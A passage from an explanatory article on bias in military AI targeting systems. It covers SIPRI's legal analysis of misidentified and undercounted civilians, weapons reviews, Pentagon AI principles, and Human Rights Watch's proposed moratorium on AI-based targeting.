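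SIPRI uses "bias" only for systemic unfairness to people, so its definition would exclude the failure of Project Maven's models in snow. Much of the same reasoning still applies, because a commander who relies on a model in conditions where it is known to fail may also be neglecting to verify the target.

### Civilians mistaken for threats

Misidentification mainly threatens the principle of distinction. Where fighters don't wear uniforms, a targeting system has to use proxies for membership of an armed group. SIPRI gives the example of groups of young men carrying weapons. If this counts as enemy behaviour in the training data, the system may classify hunters or wedding guests firing into the air as fighters. Using prepaid phones as a proxy could cause a similar error where most civilians have them.

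A targeting system trained without examples of how people with disabilities behave could classify them as hostile, for instance when a deaf man doesn't respond to a shouted order or a person with a psychosocial disability shouts back. Systems can also misidentify buildings, especially when a building's status depends on what people do there. A weapons depot is military by nature, but a house becomes a military objective only if an armed group uses it. A system might mistake a religious gathering for enemy activity.

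One workshop case concerned a loitering munition, a weapon that circles an area while searching for a target. Its designers had trained it to hold fire if it detected a person with both arms raised. It might still attack someone who surrendered in another way, and because surrender is rare, the designers would have few examples to train it on. Most participants agreed that it would be unlawful to use autonomous weapons against people if the weapons can't recognise local ways of surrendering.

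Lawyers disagree about when a biased target profile is illegal. Some of the experts SIPRI cites argue that the law requires an individual judgement in context, which a broad profile such as "armed young man" can't provide. Others respond that the law gives armies wide discretion over how to identify targets. SIPRI takes a position between the two and considers a criterion unlawful if it is unreasonable and produces systematic errors that the army could have foreseen.

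The duty to take precautions is easier to breach. In SIPRI's view, an officer violates it by acting on a mistaken recommendation without considering bias or checking further, even if the officer believed the target was a fighter. Approving a name in 20 seconds, as officers described doing with Lavender, would be very hard to reconcile with this duty. SIPRI argues that the duty also covers the system's design, so a developer who carelessly chose unrepresentative data could put the state in breach before any attack.

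### Civilians the system does not see

If software fails to detect civilians near a lawful target, the main risk is that the commander will misjudge proportionality. Suppose a military uses phone signals to estimate how many people are in a building, and only 15 of the 40 civilians inside have a phone switched on. The commander would weigh the military advantage against 15 possible deaths instead of 40, and might choose a larger bomb than the law would allow with the correct figure.

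The error can grow during a war even if nobody changes the software. SIPRI notes that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% in a conflict. Suppose a detector misses 10% of other civilians but 50% of people with disabilities, perhaps because it has seen few wheelchairs. Its overall miss rate would rise from

(0.84 × 10%) + (0.16 × 50%) = 16.4%

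to

(0.70 × 10%) + (0.30 × 50%) = 22%

An undercount does not automatically make an attack illegal, because the law judges what the commander could reasonably have expected at the time. The question is therefore whether the military should have known about the gap. SIPRI concludes that negligently failing to take reasonable steps can breach the duty of precaution, even without intent to cause harm. If intent were required, a military could protect itself by never testing for bias.

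International humanitarian law also prohibits "adverse distinction", or discrimination based on race, sex, religion and similar traits. This clearly protects prisoners and others in an army's power. It is uncertain whether the rule also covers the choice of targets, and SIPRI urges states to clarify their positions.

### Who checks a military system

Weapons reviews are the closest military equivalent of FDA clearance. SIPRI suggests that reviewers examine the training data and test whether errors differ between demographic groups. But the state that wants the weapon carries out the review and usually keeps the results secret. Some states may not treat software that only recommends targets as a weapon or method of warfare. A single review would also miss faults that appear after the system is retrained or moved to a new battlefield.

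Reviewers may not be able to inspect the data if a private company supplies the model. Some government officials told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but it is unclear how many states would insist on this. To collect better data on how local people live and move, a military may also have to put more of them under surveillance.

Most of the experts preferred to keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas and restrict their targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. That would avoid the hardest judgements about human behaviour. For software that advises a person, SIPRI recommends several layers of verification against other sources and enough time for users to challenge the output.

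No inspector can order an army to withdraw a biased model. After a suspicious strike, the military usually investigates itself. A state is responsible under international law for violations by its forces, but war-crimes prosecutors generally have to prove that an individual acted with intent or knowledge. When a bad dataset contributes to an unlawful strike, the state may therefore have broken the law even though no individual can be convicted.

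### The Pentagon's commitments on bias

In 2020, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which commits it to "take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities". The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires systems that use AI to be consistent with those principles. The same year, the US launched an international declaration on military AI that contains a similar promise but is not legally binding.

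The Pentagon does not seem to have publicly cancelled the 2020 principle, but its priorities have changed. In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, *Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rejected diversity, equity and inclusion as considerations for military AI and ruled out models with "ideological" tuning. He also argued that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment.

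Hegseth's objection to "ideological" tuning concerns how models answer questions. It does not require the military to accept a detector that misses people in wheelchairs or fails in the jungle. Commanders have their own reasons to want accurate software, but they have more reason to fix errors that waste missiles than errors that leave civilians out of a count. The Pentagon has also cut many of the staff who investigated civilian harm, and there is no public evidence that it now tests whether its targeting models perform differently for different groups of civilians.

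### The proposed moratorium

In June 2026, Human Rights Watch published *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a briefing for informal UN talks in Geneva. Together with the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, it called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, including software that advises people. Human Rights Watch also wants states to disclose at once how they use AI in attacks, and it wants a separate treaty for autonomous weapons.

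The moratorium would last until states met several conditions. They would have to stop using unreliable data and data gathered in violation of human rights, and make sure that people could keep up with the system's speed and scale. Systems would also need to be predictable, reliable and explainable, with records that let investigators trace what happened.

Human Rights Watch gives three main reasons. Militaries are using AI before they have tested it properly, and data from one war may be a poor test of how it will perform in another. The speed of AI-assisted attacks can make it impossible to take the precautions the law requires. And people tend to defer to the software when they can't see why it chose a target or how unreliable its data is.

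The law requires only "feasible" precautions, so an officer with two minutes to decide has to do less checking than one with two days. One of Human Rights Watch's strongest arguments is that a military should not be excused for checking less when it created the time pressure itself by choosing faster software. An army really does lack time when an enemy missile is already in the air, but it can usually slow down when it is working through a list of buildings.

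The military case against a moratorium also starts from speed. In 2025, British forces in Estonia tested a system called ASGARD that was meant to cut the time from finding a target to attacking it from hours or days to minutes. An army that gave up such a system while its opponent kept one could lose soldiers or the war, and verifying that a rival had stopped using software on its own computers would be very difficult. Supporters of military AI can also argue that existing law is enough if armies follow it, and that a pause would remove tools that protect civilians, such as the software that spotted a shepherd faster than an analyst did.

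The first argument is a serious obstacle to any moratorium that rivals don't join. The claim about protecting civilians is weaker, because militaries have published almost no evidence for it. A moratorium also seems able to allow the protective uses, since software that only warns of a civilian or flags a school on an old target list is not obviously "the basis" for an attack. Human Rights Watch would need to define that phrase more precisely and specify how explainable a system must be. If no modern neural network could meet that standard, the moratorium would amount to a permanent ban.

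The demand for transparency is easier to defend because a military could publish its overall error rates, its test conditions and the number of strikes that involved AI without revealing where it will attack next. But the call has no legal force, and no major military appears to have agreed to either part of it.
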